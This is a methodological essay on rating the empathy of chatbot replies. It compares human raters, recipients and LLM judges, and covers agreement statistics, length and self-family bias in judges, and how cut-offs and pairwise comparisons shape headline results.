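Some studies that ask a single empathy question report much better agreement. In *Physician Versus Large Language Model Chatbot Responses to Web-Based Questions* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), three chief physicians rated replies to 239 questions from autistic patients in China. Each question had one reply from a physician, one from ChatGPT and one from the Chinese chatbot ERNIE Bot. The scale had only labels, from "lacking" to "very humane", yet the ICC for empathy was 0.86.

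In *Accuracy and empathy of AI-based conversational chatbots* (Shehab, Bhattacharjee and colleagues, 2026), eight dental specialists rated 42 chatbot replies to questions about jaw disorders. They scored empathy from 0 to 2 without a practice session or example replies. The ICC was 0.62.

Neither team states whether its ICC is for a single rater or for the average of all of them. Reversing the Spearman–Brown formula shows how much this matters:

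single-rater ICC = average-rater ICC ÷ (*k* − (*k* − 1) × average-rater ICC)

With *k* = 3 physicians, an average-rater ICC of 0.86 means about 0.68 for one physician. With *k* = 8 specialists, 0.62 means about 0.17 for one specialist. The possibilities are:

| Study | Raters | Reported ICC | One rater, if the reported ICC is for a single rater | One rater, if it is for the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
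| He and colleagues | 3 physicians | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.68 |
| Shehab and colleagues | 8 dental specialists | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.17 |

If the physicians' figure is for averaged ratings and the dental specialists' is for a single rater, individual raters agreed almost equally well in the two studies (0.68 and 0.62). If both figures are for averaged ratings, the physicians agreed far better.

The difference between consistency and absolute agreement could matter just as much. Shehab and colleagues used a two-way random-effects model, which Koo and Li's guideline allows for either form, and He and colleagues don't name a model. *When Can We Trust LLMs in Mental Health?* (2025) compares language models' scores with experts' and reports ICCs for empathy and helpfulness of 0.73 to 0.91 for consistency but 0.29 to 0.74 for absolute agreement.

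The physicians might also really have agreed better than the dental specialists, because they all worked in child psychiatry or paediatric health care and compared human replies with those of two quite different chatbots. The dental specialists came from four specialities and saw only chatbot replies. Shehab and colleagues think the lack of practice and examples may also have lowered agreement.

However, the physicians' agreement may be inflated because they were coauthors of the paper. He and colleagues warn that raters who hoped for clear differences between the sources might have given more extreme scores. Extreme scores in the same direction would raise the ICC. The physicians didn't know who had written each reply, but they may sometimes have been able to guess.

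So an ICC of 0.86 does not show that a label-only scale works as well as an anchored one. Raters in Chi and colleagues' study had detailed anchors, and the experts' agreement still ranged from a kappa of 0.80 on soothing to 0.40 on endorsement.

### Whose view should count

Experts who agree with each other may still misjudge how a reply feels to the person who receives it. Kumar and colleagues could check this for six of the Perceived Empathy questions, because the people who had shared their troubles had also rated the replies. On these questions, the median kappa with the recipients' ratings was 0.33 for the crowd and 0.11 for the experts. The crowd's kappas with the experts were between 0.14 and 0.20, so the crowd agreed more with the recipients than with the experts.

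This could mean that ordinary readers have a better sense of what comforts people, but Kumar and colleagues suspect that both groups scored generously. The crowd gave high scores, and the recipients mostly gave 5, 6 or 7 out of 7, perhaps because they felt it would be rude to mark down someone who had tried to help. Two generous groups can have a higher weighted kappa than a generous group and a strict one, even if they agree no more about which replies are better.

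Correlations would help to separate these explanations. If the crowd's scores also correlated more strongly with the recipients' scores, generosity alone couldn't be the reason. Either way, 0.33 is low, so a study that reports crowd ratings as the views of "users" is relying on a weak substitute.

Laypeople can also be less generous than experts. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Information quality, readability, and empathy of AI-generated public mental health information*, had two psychiatrists and two volunteers without medical training rate eight chatbots' replies to 48 questions about mental health. Both pairs used a label-only scale from 1 to 5, and the volunteers took the viewpoint of someone looking for information. The psychiatrists gave a 4 or 5 to 109 of the 384 replies (28%), and the volunteers to 46 (12%). The psychiatrists gave a 4 or 5 to seven of GPT-5.2's replies, and the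 volunteers to none.

With only two people in each group, the gap may reflect the raters' individual temperaments. The questions also asked for information, so the volunteers may have found careful explanations cold where the psychiatrists saw good practice. But both pairs gave high scores most often to Gemini 3.0 Pro and DeepSeek-V3, so the choice of raters changed the share of replies that passed the mark of 4 much more than it changed which chatbots did best.

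The volunteers were still imagining someone else's reaction, but in *SENSE-7* (Suh, Le and colleagues, 2025) the recipients rated the replies themselves. The 109 participants worked for a large technology company and had 695 conversations with a chatbot about their own concerns, from writing tasks to distressing situations. After each conversation, they rated every chatbot reply from 1 ("very poor") to 5 ("very good") for empathy overall and on seven dimensions.

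Some of the dimensions would be very hard for an observer to judge, including whether the chatbot takes account of the user's circumstances, such as their beliefs and history, and whether it remembers earlier conversations. For example, an observer who reads "How did the presentation go?" can't tell whether the user was pleased that the chatbot remembered or had been trying to forget the presentation.

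Suh and colleagues found that judgements of empathy were highly individual. Participants' comments revealed expectations that didn't appear in the conversation. People who habitually deal with emotions by rethinking the situation wanted less empathy when they discussed personal or work problems. A single poor reply also substantially lowered ratings of the whole conversation. Rating replies separately and averaging the scores could easily hide this effect.

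Recipients' ratings also have drawbacks. The average rating was "good" or "very good" in 604 (90%) of the 672 conversations that Suh and colleagues could anonymise, which leaves little room to tell one good chatbot from another. The models were old ones such as GPT-4 and Llama 2, and many of the conversations were about ordinary tasks, so people in serious distress might use the scale differently.

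Researchers also can't calculate agreement between recipients, as they would between observers, because a private reply has only one recipient. They could ask that person to rate the reply again the next day, but a different rating might reflect a change in how the person feels about it rather than a careless first rating.

A questionnaire can reduce this problem by asking the recipient several related questions. *Perceived Empathy of Technology Scale (PETS)* (Schmidmaier, Rupp and colleagues, 2024) presents one for chatbots, robots and other interactive systems. Users move a slider between 0 and 100 to show how far they agree with each of ten statements. Six statements, such as "The system sympathized with me", concern emotional responsiveness. The other four, such as "The system understood my needs", concern understanding and trust.

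Schmidmaier and colleagues began with 100 statements from interviews with experts and cut them down in tests with several hundred people. Most single-question scales get far less development. But the participants responded to recorded scenarios rather than to replies about their own troubles, so the scale still needs testing with distressed users.

Two of its statements are also poorly suited to scoring wording. A chatbot could score higher on "The system expressed emotions" by claiming to feel sad, and ratings of "I trusted the system" could depend mostly on whether the chatbot's facts were right. Ten statements would be too many to rate after every reply but are manageable at the end of a conversation.

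The choice of rater should depend on the claim a team wants to make. Trained raters are the best choice for a claim about what replies contain, for example that one chatbot validates feelings more often than another. These raters don't need to be academics, but they must follow the rating guide. A claim that replies sound caring to the general public calls for a large and varied group of laypeople. Only the users who received the replies can support a claim that they felt understood.

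If a team has the budget for two groups of raters, trained raters and recipients are probably the most useful pair. Someone should read any reply that trained raters score high and its recipient scores low. The scale may leave something out, or the recipient may have wanted an answer but got sympathy.

### Running the rating

Instructions for raters should be short, because crowdworkers on small tasks tend to skip complex guidelines, as Kumar and colleagues note. A single page could hold the level descriptions, one or two examples for each level and the rules for advice and offers of help. It should also list what to ignore. Wang and colleagues, for example, told their raters to focus on empathic communication, not on medical accuracy, readability or sources. Recipients should get much less guidance, because a rule such as "stock sympathy scores 2" would replace the reaction the team wants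 to record.

Next, raters score a set of practice replies alone, compare their scores with a key and discuss the differences. The set should include the awkward cases, which for the bereavement scale would be the offer to draft an email, the long message of stock sympathy and the 11-word reply that scores a 4. About twenty replies may be enough to reveal a misunderstanding, but not to estimate agreement precisely. Anyone who still ignores the rules after a second batch shouldn't rate the real replies. The team should leave the practice replies out of the results because the raters have already seen the answers.

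Training can also make agreement less useful as evidence. If raters practise until they all match the designer, their agreement shows that people can learn the scale, but no longer shows how untrained readers would react. When one rater keeps objecting to a rule for a good reason, it may be better to change the rule than to retrain the rater.

Raters also shouldn't know who or what wrote each reply. According to *Calibrating trust in generative artificial intelligence for clinical communication*, Rubin and colleagues found in nine studies with 6,282 participants that people rated identical AI replies as more empathic when told that humans wrote them. Removing the chatbot's name is not always enough. Shehab and colleagues also removed emojis and distinctive formatting, and He and colleagues deleted phrases that gave the chatbots away. These edits make the source harder to guess, but they can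 change what the team is measuring, because an emoji may be part of a reply's warmth. Teams should record every edit and make the same kinds of edit to all the replies.

Code names can also reveal the source of a reply. Kiuchi and colleagues labelled three versions of a simulated counsellor Moon, Star and Sun, and kept the same labels throughout. A rater who had disliked Moon twice could therefore expect to dislike it again. Giving every reply a new random label avoids this.

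Each rater should get the replies in a different random order. A plain reply looks colder after five gushing ones, and raters may become stricter or more careless as they tire. If everyone sees the same order, these effects shift the scores of the same replies for every rater, which can look like agreement. Repeating a few replies, far apart, shows whether each rater gives them the same score both times. Including a few plainly cold replies will show whether a rater who gives only 4s and 5s is still reading.

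All the raters should finish scoring a batch before they discuss it. Otherwise, the most senior or talkative person can decide everyone's scores. The two psychiatrists in Wang and colleagues' study scored separately, then brought in a senior colleague to resolve disagreements. Before those discussions, their mean ICC was 0.81. That mean also covers scales for the quality and sourcing of information, so their agreement on empathy alone could have been higher or lower.

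After the discussion, the agreed score belongs in a new column beside the original ones, with a short note explaining any change. If most of the notes concern the same rule, the team can rewrite it before the next batch. The team can also use the original scores to see when a compromise has hidden a real dispute. In Jafari and colleagues' data on how clearly chatbots stated their limits, one psychiatrist gave 170 replies a 4, and another gave 163 of those same replies a 2. An average of 3 would wrongly suggest that both found those 163 replies middling.

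## Using language models as raters

Expert rating is slow. For *When Can We Trust LLMs in Mental Health?*, reviewing 1,000 conversations with ten replies each took roughly 80 to 170 hours. Many researchers therefore use an LLM judge, a large language model prompted to score replies in place of a human rater. On some questions, LLM judges agree with experts about as well as experts agree with each other. But the LLM judges tend to score too high and often fail to distinguish a good reply from a slightly better one.

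### From prompt to score

The prompt contains much the same material as a human rater's guide: the level descriptions, perhaps some scored examples, the user's message and the reply. The model returns a score and a short reason. It might give a 2 to the long message of stock sympathy for the person whose mother died, with the reason that "no words can take away the pain" could be said to anyone who is grieving.

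Kumar and colleagues gave their judges an explanation of empathic communication, three conversations with experts' scores, and then the conversation to score. They set the temperature, which controls how random the output is, to zero. The prompts in *Modeling of Therapist-Client Dynamics in Psychotherapy Using LLM-Based Assessments* rely mostly on definitions. For empathy, the model writes an explanation of up to 70 words, citing phrases from the reply, before giving a score. The researchers averaged three runs. They found that asking for specific cues made scores more consistent, and that simplifying a definition reduced noise more than elaborating it did.

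The next step is to compare the judge's scores with human scores on a held-out set of replies that nobody used when writing the prompt. *Between Help and Harm* (2025), a study of how chatbots handle mental health crises, gives an example. Two experts independently scored replies from 1 to 5 for appropriateness, and each candidate judge scored the same replies three times. The researchers calculated each judge's average error, the share of its scores within one point of the experts' scores, and how often it scored too high or too low. They then used the judge that agreed best with the experts.

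A team that tries five prompts and keeps the best one needs to do the final check on new replies, because luck probably raised that prompt's score a little on the first set.

### How close judges come to experts

Kumar and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet answer the same 21 questions as their experts and crowdworkers. The three models gave similar scores, so the paper reports mainly Gemini's. Its median weighted kappa with the experts was 0.60, against 0.58 between pairs of experts and 0.33 between the experts and the crowd. These are some of the individual results:

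| What the question asks about | Pairs of experts | Experts and judge |
|---|---|---|
| Encouraging the person to say more | 0.62–0.73 | 0.86 |
| Questions that explore feelings | 0.74–0.84 | 0.76 |
| Practical support, including advice | 0.69–0.81 | 0.74 |
| Unsolicited advice | 0.54–0.70 | 0.66 |
| Validating emotions | 0.25–0.58 | 0.63 |
| Understanding of feelings (single five-point rating) | 0.51–0.62 | 0.35 |
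| Dismissing emotions | 0.35–0.51 | 0.17 |

The judge tended to do well on the questions where experts agreed with each other. Across the 21 questions, the correlation between its kappas and the experts' kappas was 0.67, compared with 0.17 for the crowd.

The title of Northwestern University's *Northwestern study finds LLMs are generally reliable for judging empathic communications* (2026) is a fair summary of the results for the 21 questions as a whole. But the judge reached only 0.35 on the single rating, which is the kind of question most chatbot studies ask. The question's vague wording can't be the whole explanation, because the experts reached at least 0.51 with the same wording. The judge also did badly on the fluency and relevance of those conversations (0.27 and 0.23), so something about the conversations themselves may have made them difficult for it to rate.

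The 0.17 for dismissing emotions is more worrying, because a developer would particularly want a judge to catch replies that belittle someone, and here the judge did little better than chance.

The median of 0.60 looks better than it is for two reasons. Kumar and colleagues compared the judge with the median of three experts' scores, which is less noisy than the single expert's scores used for the 0.58. People also wrote all the supportive replies, so the study doesn't test how well a judge rates chatbot replies. Chi and colleagues report similar kappas, 0.63 to 0.72, for two other judges, also compared with averaged expert scores.

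### Why there is no correct label

Researchers often test a language model judge by counting how often it matches the experts' median score, which they treat as the correct answer. Kumar and colleagues object that their experts disagreed for good reasons, so no single score should count as correct. If two experts have a kappa of 0.30 on a question, a judge that also reaches 0.30 has done as well as anyone could expect, and the question probably needs rewriting. A judge with a kappa of 0.30 has failed if the experts reach 0.80 with each other.

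The usual measure for this kind of test is F1, which is calculated for each point on the scale and then averaged. For a rating of 4, for example, it combines the share of the judge's 4s that are correct with the share of all true 4s that the judge identified. The average ranges from 0 to 1.

F1 does not measure how far off a wrong score is. In set A, the ten replies used earlier to explain kappa, the two raters matched on six and differed by one point on four. If rater 1's scores are the correct labels, rater 2's F1 is 0.59. If rater 2's four wrong scores are rearranged among those four replies so that they miss by one, two, three and four points, F1 is still 0.59, but weighted kappa drops from 0.89 to 0.17.

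Some researchers turn the scale into a pass or fail before calculating F1, so the result depends on the pass mark. Rater 2's F1 in set A is 1 with a pass mark of 4 but 0.50 with a pass mark of 5. In real data, Kumar and colleagues compared one expert's ratings of how accepted a person would feel with the crowd's, and found that F1 ranged from 0.45 to 0.95 depending on the pass mark.

F1 also tends to be higher on shorter scales, where raters are more likely to match by chance. The experts' average F1 was 0.64 on EPITOME's three-point scale and 0.32 on Perceived Empathy's seven-point scale, but their average kappa was lower on EPITOME (0.46 against 0.60). Judging by F1, a reader would have picked the wrong framework as the more reliable one. And if most replies deserve the same score, a judge can get a high F1 by scoring those correctly, even if it gets the rest wrong.

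### Good rankings, inflated scores

*When Can We Trust LLMs in Mental Health?* reports the largest comparison of LLM judges with experts. Its dataset, MentalAlign-70k, contains 1,000 counselling conversations, each with one human reply and nine replies by language models. Three experts with psychiatric training scored the replies from 1 to 5 on seven attributes, without knowing their source. Four LLM judges did the same, giving 70,000 ratings each. The analysis excludes each judge's ratings of its own model family.

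For empathy, the results were:

| Judge | Consistency ICC (95% interval) | Absolute-agreement ICC | Average inflation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.91 (0.43–0.96) | 0.47 | +0.64 |
| o4-mini | 0.88 (0.48–0.95) | 0.50 | +0.58 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.84 (0.40–0.92) | 0.38 | +0.70 |
| GPT-4o | 0.84 (0.33–0.89) | 0.29 | +0.82 |

All four judges ranked the models in roughly the same order as the experts did, but scored the models' replies well over half a point too high. The intervals are wide because each ICC compares only nine averages, one per model.

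Errors on single replies were much larger than those averages. The mean squared error for individual empathy scores was between 1.12 and 1.39. Subtracting the square of each judge's average inflation leaves a typical error of almost 0.9 points, although some of that comes from the experts' own inconsistency. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) found the same pattern for traits such as boldness and guardedness. Judges' scores for single samples had correlations of only 0.14 to 0.60 with people's scores, but agreement improved substantially when the researchers compared averages for each model.

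*When Can We Trust LLMs in Mental Health?* suggests calibration for judges that rank well but score too high. Simply subtracting the average inflation from every score wouldn't work well for empathy. The experts gave GPT-4o's replies an average of 4.60, so on a five-point scale Gemini could inflate that average by at most 0.40. Since Gemini's average inflation across all the chatbots was 0.70, it must have inflated some weaker models' scores by more than that. This narrows the gap between good and bad chatbots, and subtracting the same amount from every score doesn't restore it.

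Judges were most consistent with the experts on guidance and informativeness (0.85 to 0.95) and least consistent on relevance and safety (0.26 to 0.73). The paper suggests that rating safety and relevance may need expertise that the judges lack. The narrow range of safety scores is probably also part of the reason, because the experts' average was about 4.7, which left little difference between models for a judge to detect.

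### Where people disagree, models do too

*Modeling of Therapist-Client Dynamics* compares GPT-4o-mini with trained psychology students on what therapists said in real sessions. The ICCs for the four aspects of empathy were:

| Aspect | Between students | GPT-4o-mini and students |
|---|---|---|
| Exploration | 0.83 | 0.73 |
| Interpretation | 0.76 | 0.75 |
| Reflection | 0.65 | 0.66 |
| Emotional reaction | 0.63 | 0.60 |

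The model did worst on emotional reactions and reflection, where the students also agreed least. The ICCs are for averaged ratings, so they are all higher than they would be for single ratings. With three students, an ICC of 0.63 for the average corresponds to about 0.37 for one student.

The researchers later gave the same prompts to five more models, including some from 2026. The mean ICC for the three EPITOME aspects rose from 0.70 with GPT-4o-mini to 0.80 with GPT-5.5 and 0.84 with Claude Sonnet 4.6. The other studies used older models, so their results may understate how well current models can rate replies, at least those written by humans. No model was best on every measure. Claude Opus 4.8 had an ICC of 0.82 on empathy but the lowest ICC of the six models on rapport between therapist and client.

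### Picking the more empathic reply

Shi and colleagues validated their judges on pairs of replies rather than on absolute scores. For each question, GPT-4o wrote an empathetic reply and a colder one with similar length and content, and GPT-4o-mini wrote a short neutral one. Three to five people rated each reply from 1 to 5. The reply with the higher median rating in a pair counted as more empathetic, and each judge was tested on whether it picked the same one.

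Gemini 2.5 Flash matched people on 80% of pairs and GPT-4o on 78%. An older automatic measure, the SOCIOT warmth score, managed 31%. But the 80% is an average of two very different results:

| Evaluator | Empathetic or short neutral reply | Empathetic or colder reply of similar length | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 99.7% | 59.7% | 79.7% |
| GPT-4o | 98.7% | 57.2% | 77.9% |
| Shi and colleagues' five-level classifier | 90.7% | 60.7% | 75.7% |
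| SOCIOT warmth score | 11.7% | 50.7% | 31.2% |

The first comparison is easy, and a judge that always chose the longer reply would probably do well on it. On the second, the judges did only a little better than guessing. GPT-4o scored 50.25% on everyday questions about topics such as grief, burnout and money worries.

Errors in the human labels may explain some of those misses. No participant rated both replies in a pair, so a lenient group could have rated the colder reply and a strict group the warmer one. With labels like these, even a perfect judge wouldn't reach 100%. Still, the results are no reason to trust a judge with a subtle difference in tone.

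Testing whether a judge scores the better of two replies higher doesn't check its absolute scores. A judge passes whether it gives the replies a 5 and a 4 or a 2 and a 1. GPT-4o and Gemini did almost equally well at picking replies, but on one of the two question sets, GPT-4o gave Llama-3.1-8B's replies an average equivalent to 3.6 out of 5, while Gemini gave them 3.1. Llama's average would therefore meet a threshold of 3.5 with GPT-4o as the judge but not with Gemini. The test also doesn't check whether scores are comparable between replies to different messages, because both replies in a pair answer the same message.

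In an experiment where people comforted a language model, Kumar and colleagues found that the odds of participants agreeing with a model rater about which of two conversations was more empathic rose by about 11% for each extra point between the rater's scores. A difference of a few tenths of a point on one pair of replies is therefore very weak evidence that people would find one more empathic.

### Longer replies get higher scores

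The most direct evidence on how reply length affects ratings comes from *Detection != Reliable Control* (2026), which tested whether altering a model's internal representation of empathy changes the empathy scores of its replies. A GPT-4o judge scored replies 0.0067 points higher per additional word, about two thirds of a point per 100 words. The alteration seemed to lower cognitive empathy scores by 0.40 points, but the drop shrank to 0.13 when the researchers compared replies of equal length to the same prompt. A drop that small could easily be due to chance.

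This correction may remove too much, because a longer reply can contain more real acknowledgement. A second scoring tool, which reads only the start of each reply, showed a drop of about 0.2 with or without the correction.

LLM judges also favor longer answers in other kinds of rating. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), answers to medical questions scored 0.59 higher on the rubric for each doubling in length, even when the question and judge were the same. People also prefer longer replies, but perhaps less strongly. *MTalk-Bench* (2025), which covers spoken dialogue, reports a length bias of 17.3% for LLM judges and 12.9% for humans.

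The SOCIOT score seems to have the opposite problem. "OK." scored 0.153 and a 23-word expression of sympathy scored 0.091, which helps to explain why choosing replies by this score nearly always produced the short neutral one. All eight test phrases that Shi and colleagues tried scored between 0.09 and 0.19, so the measure hardly distinguished between them.

### Shared blind spots

LLM judges bunch their scores too, usually near the top. In MentalAlign-70k, the four judges' average empathy scores ranged from 4.57 to 4.78. *aipsy-judge* (Keeman and Keeman, 2026) tested seven smaller open models as judges and found only one usable. Some of the others often failed to return a readable score, and the rest gave nearly everything a 4 or 5. One of these lenient models, Qwen3-14B, caught under 2% of the failures that larger judges had flagged.

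The larger judges agreed poorly on empathy, both with one another and with a psychologist. Keeman and Keeman had GPT-5.4-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash score 3,000 messages by models from the same three companies, on scales from 0 to 5. Krippendorff's alpha among the judges was 0.24 for empathy, the lowest of the six scales, though two others had a slightly lower ICC than empathy's 0.30. The ICC between the judges' average empathy scores and a psychologist's was 0.18.

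The judges' instructions capped the score for performative warmth at 3. In the largest disagreements, they gave warm but hollow replies a 4 or 5 where the psychologist gave a 1 or 2. In one conversation, a user was holding blades, and the chatbot answered warmly without offering crisis resources or involving the parent who was there. Gemini gave the reply a 5 for empathy and the psychologist gave it a 0.

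Keeman and Keeman attribute the problem to training on human approval, which rewards warmth in chatbots and also shapes the models that judge them. If they are right, averaging several judges won't help. Their explanation is plausible, but the evidence depends on one psychologist, who helped design the scales, and the paper promotes the lab's own judge.

Two other studies had similar results, though. In *EmplifAI* (2026), which covers Japanese medical conversations, a Gemini judge gave perfect 5s to polite, constructive replies that human raters judged very differently. *Exploring Safety Alignment Evaluation of LLMs in Chinese Mental Health Dialogues* (2025) lists mistaking stereotyped, superficial replies for empathetic ones as a common error.

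Judges may also favour their own model family. In the aipsy-judge study, Gemini scored Google's replies 0.99 points higher than the other two judges did. Most of that is general leniency, because it scored 0.70 points higher across all the replies. Claude scored its own family's replies 0.12 points lower than the other judges did, but it scored 0.64 points lower across all the replies, so it rated its own family relatively generously. *Play Favorites* (2025) found substantial family bias in GPT and Claude judges on other tasks, and the bias remained after the researchers controlled for length.

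### When a judge can replace people

The evidence supports using a language model judge to compare chatbots by their average scores over many replies, provided it scores content that experts can agree on, such as whether a reply asks about feelings or gives advice. Before using the judge, the team should have at least two experts score a held-out set of the chatbots' own replies. The judge is suitable if it agrees with each expert about as well as the experts agree with each other.

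The set should include some long, hollow replies and some short, good ones, because a judge that scores only on length or warmth will misrate them. Using a judge from a different model family than any of the chatbots being compared is also safer.

People are still needed for pass marks, safety questions and close calls between two good replies. They are also needed for claims about how ordinary readers or recipients feel. In the study by Kumar and colleagues, Gemini's median kappa with the crowd was only 0.30, and its kappa on the single empathy rating was 0.00.

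A team that switches to a new judge model has to test it on the whole held-out set, even if the prompt stays the same. The team should also rescore the old replies, since a more lenient judge could otherwise make a chatbot seem to improve when it hasn't.

A language model judge needs to be checked again when its prompt changes. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review, concludes that judges remain sensitive to prompt design and language, and cites a case where performance was lower in Kinyarwanda than in English. If the team revises the prompt after studying the judge's mistakes on the held-out set, the next test needs new replies.

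Existing human scores are little help in checking a judge on a new kind of distress. The study of Chinese mental health dialogues found more misjudgements about suicidal intention than about existential crises or self-injury without suicidal intent. A judge that did well on job loss and bereavement therefore needs a new human-scored set before anyone relies on it for messages about suicide. A new version of the chatbot also needs a check, though a smaller one, because if its replies are warmer than before, the judge may give nearly all of them a 5.

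## Turning ratings into a result

Most readers will remember one number from a study, even if it collected thousands of scores. The best-known number in this field is from Ayers, Poliak and colleagues (2023), who reported in *Comparing Physician and Artificial Intelligence Chatbot Responses to Patient Questions* that empathetic replies were 9.8 times as common from ChatGPT as from physicians.

The researchers took 195 questions from r/AskDocs, a Reddit forum where verified physicians answer the public, and put each one to GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. Three members of a team of five health professionals read each question with the physician's and the chatbot's replies, in random order and without the writers' names. They picked the better reply, then scored both for quality of information and for "empathy or bedside manner". The points on the empathy scale had labels, from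 "not empathetic" (1) to "very empathetic" (5), but no further definitions.

Ayers and colleagues averaged the three scores for each reply. ChatGPT's replies averaged 3.65 for empathy and the physicians' averaged 2.15. They counted a reply as empathetic if its average was 4 or more, which was true of 88 of ChatGPT's replies (45.1%) and 9 of the physicians' (4.6%).

### Averages and cut-offs

The ratio of 9.8 depends heavily on using 4 as the cut-off. By the paper's figures, 85.1% of ChatGPT's replies and 19.5% of the physicians' averaged at least 3. Lowering the cut-off to 3 therefore reduces the ratio to 4.4 but widens the gap from 41 percentage points to 66.

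An invented example shows why. Suppose raters score 100 replies from each of two chatbots:

| Chatbot | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 30 | 40 | 15 | 5 | 2.75 |
| B | 5 | 15 | 30 | 30 | 20 | 3.45 |

The same scores can produce any of these headlines:

| Cut-off | A's replies that reach it | B's replies that reach it | Ratio | Difference |
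|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 or more | 90 | 95 | 1.1 | 5 |
| 3 or more | 60 | 80 | 1.3 | 20 |
| 4 or more | 20 | 50 | 2.5 | 30 |
| 5 | 5 | 20 | 4.0 | 15 |

The ratio climbs because A has so few replies at the top, which makes the divisor small. The small divisor also makes the ratio unstable. In the study by Ayers and colleagues, five more physician replies rated 4 or higher would have lowered the ratio from 9.8 to 6.3. A standard approximation, which ignores the pairing of replies, gives a 95% interval of roughly 5 to 19 for the 9.8 ratio.

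Applying a cut-off to the average score can give a different result from the majority of raters. With a cut-off of 4, a reply scored 4, 4 and 3 doesn't count as empathetic because its average is 3.67, even though two of the three raters scored it as empathetic.

Means avoid cut-offs and use every score, but they treat the step from 1 to 2 as equal to the step from 4 to 5. Percentage differences between means are also misleading, because they depend on where the numbering starts. Ayers and colleagues describe the physicians' replies as 41% less empathetic, because 2.15 is 41% below 3.65. If the same five labels had run from 0 to 4, the means would have been 1.15 and 2.65, and the same replies would have been 57% less empathetic. Reporting the difference as "1.5 points lower on a five-point scale" avoids this problem.

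Another option is to report the chance that a random reply from B outscores a random reply from A, counting ties as half. In the example, this is 68%. The figure needs no cut-off and doesn't assume equal steps between scale points, but it doesn't show whether either chatbot is good.

A team that wants a cut-off should choose it before seeing the scores and base it on how the scale defines its levels. On the bereavement scale, for example, a team could choose 4 because it is the lowest level at which a reply treats the feeling as understandable. Publishing the number of replies at each level lets readers try other cut-offs.

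### Raters with different standards

Averages also combine raters who use the scale differently. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), a study of experts' aesthetic judgements, individual raters' mean scores ranged from 2.30 to 3.65. Some raters gave the extreme scores, 1 and 5, in 10% of their ratings, and others in as many as 81%.

The usual adjustment is to subtract each rater's mean from their scores. If a strict rater gives two replies a 2 and a 3, and a lenient rater gives them a 4 and a 5, both end up with −0.5 and +0.5. Dividing by the spread of each rater's scores also corrects for raters who favour the extremes. These adjustments are fair only if the raters saw a similar mix of replies, because someone who happened to get the warmest ones would look lenient without being so. The adjusted scores no longer show whether the replies were good, so the raw scores are still necessary.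 It is simpler to have every rater score both chatbots' replies to the same messages.

Adjustments of this kind don't help when raters prefer different chatbots. Sadab and Sakhawat (2026), in *Two Emojis of Difference*, had three people score eight language models' emoji summaries of 290 Bangla sentences. In the usual analysis, which treats those three people as the only raters who matter, 19 of the 28 pairs of models differed significantly. When Sadab and Sakhawat treated the raters as a sample of all possible raters, none did. Leaving out one rater changed the top-scoring model in two of the three cases. They estimate that a reliable ranking would take 27 raters, and that with only three, no number of sentences would be enough.

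Emoji summaries are very different from supportive replies, and the best and worst models in the emoji study were only 0.34 points apart. A gap of 1.5 points, as in the study by Ayers and colleagues, is much less likely to disappear with different raters. But a developer who asks three colleagues to choose between two similar chatbots could easily have the same problem as the emoji study.

Ayers and colleagues report no agreement coefficient. They argue that the confidence intervals reflect disagreement between raters, which is true if the disagreement is random. But the intervals would stay narrow if all five raters, who were also coauthors of the paper, shared a preference.

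### Choosing between two replies

Raters can pick the warmer of two replies instead of scoring each one. People tend to agree more on this because they don't need to share a standard for what deserves a 4. If one rater always scores a point higher than another, both would still make the same choices.

Shi and colleagues saw this pattern in their empathy ratings, although they never asked anyone to choose. *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* compares the two methods directly. Individual raters' rankings matched the group's ranking a little more closely when they chose between pairs (correlations of 0.78 to 0.92) than when they gave scores (0.71 to 0.87).

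The largest example for emotional support is *HEART* (2026), a benchmark built on 300 conversations in which someone describes a problem to a supporter. Three people and 16 language models each wrote the supporter's next message. Five raters judged each pair of messages without knowing who had written them, chose the better one and marked how strongly they preferred it.

When raters compared a person's message with a model's, they chose the model's 46.8% of the time and the person's 35.8%; the remaining 17.4% were ties. On 20 conversations where the person seeking help was hostile or resistant, the leading models did no better than people.

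Pairs of human raters agreed on 79.5% of choices. Random answers to a two-way choice would already agree 50% of the time, which is partly why this figure looks so much better than the agreement on most five-point scales. Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is 0.673. This is almost exactly what 79.5% agreement gives if ties count as a third answer, but two equally common answers would give 0.59. Yet the methods section states that raters could not choose a tie. The paper also contradicts itself on whether the human raters saw its scoring guide.

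*HEART* turns the choices into a ranking with the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each writer a strength that best accounts for all the wins and losses. On the paper's scale, where 1500 is the average, the strengths translate back into chances of winning:

chance that X beats Y = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((Y's score − X's score) ÷ 400))

GPT-5 came first with a score of 1612, and the best of the three human replies to each conversation scored 1510. By the formula, GPT-5 would beat that human reply about 64% of the time. Polaris 4.0 came second. It is made by Hippocratic AI, where several of the paper's authors work, so an independent replication would be valuable.

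These scores only compare chatbots with one another. Adding ten terrible chatbots to the benchmark would raise the other chatbots' scores even if their replies stayed the same. A cold reply can also win its pair if the other reply was colder. Detecting that coldness requires rating the reply against a described level of empathy.

Raters' choices can even conflict with their average scores. In the study by Ayers and colleagues, one patient asked about a lingering cough. ChatGPT's reply had the higher average for both quality (4.00 against 3.67) and empathy (3.00 against 2.67), yet two of the three raters preferred the physician's. Perhaps the third rater saw a bigger difference between the replies than the other two did, or the physician's reply had some merit that neither scale covered.

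Observers' choices may not match those of the person who needed support, either. In *AttuneBench*, Lubrano, Sayed and colleagues (2026) had 11 people talk to chatbots and then compare three versions of each reply they had received. The best of 11 language models predicted their choices correctly for 64.6% of pairs. In *HEART*, model judges matched the human observers 78.7% of the time. The tasks differ, and *AttuneBench* participants had written one of the three versions themselves, but a particular recipient's preferences do seem harder to predict than observers' choices.

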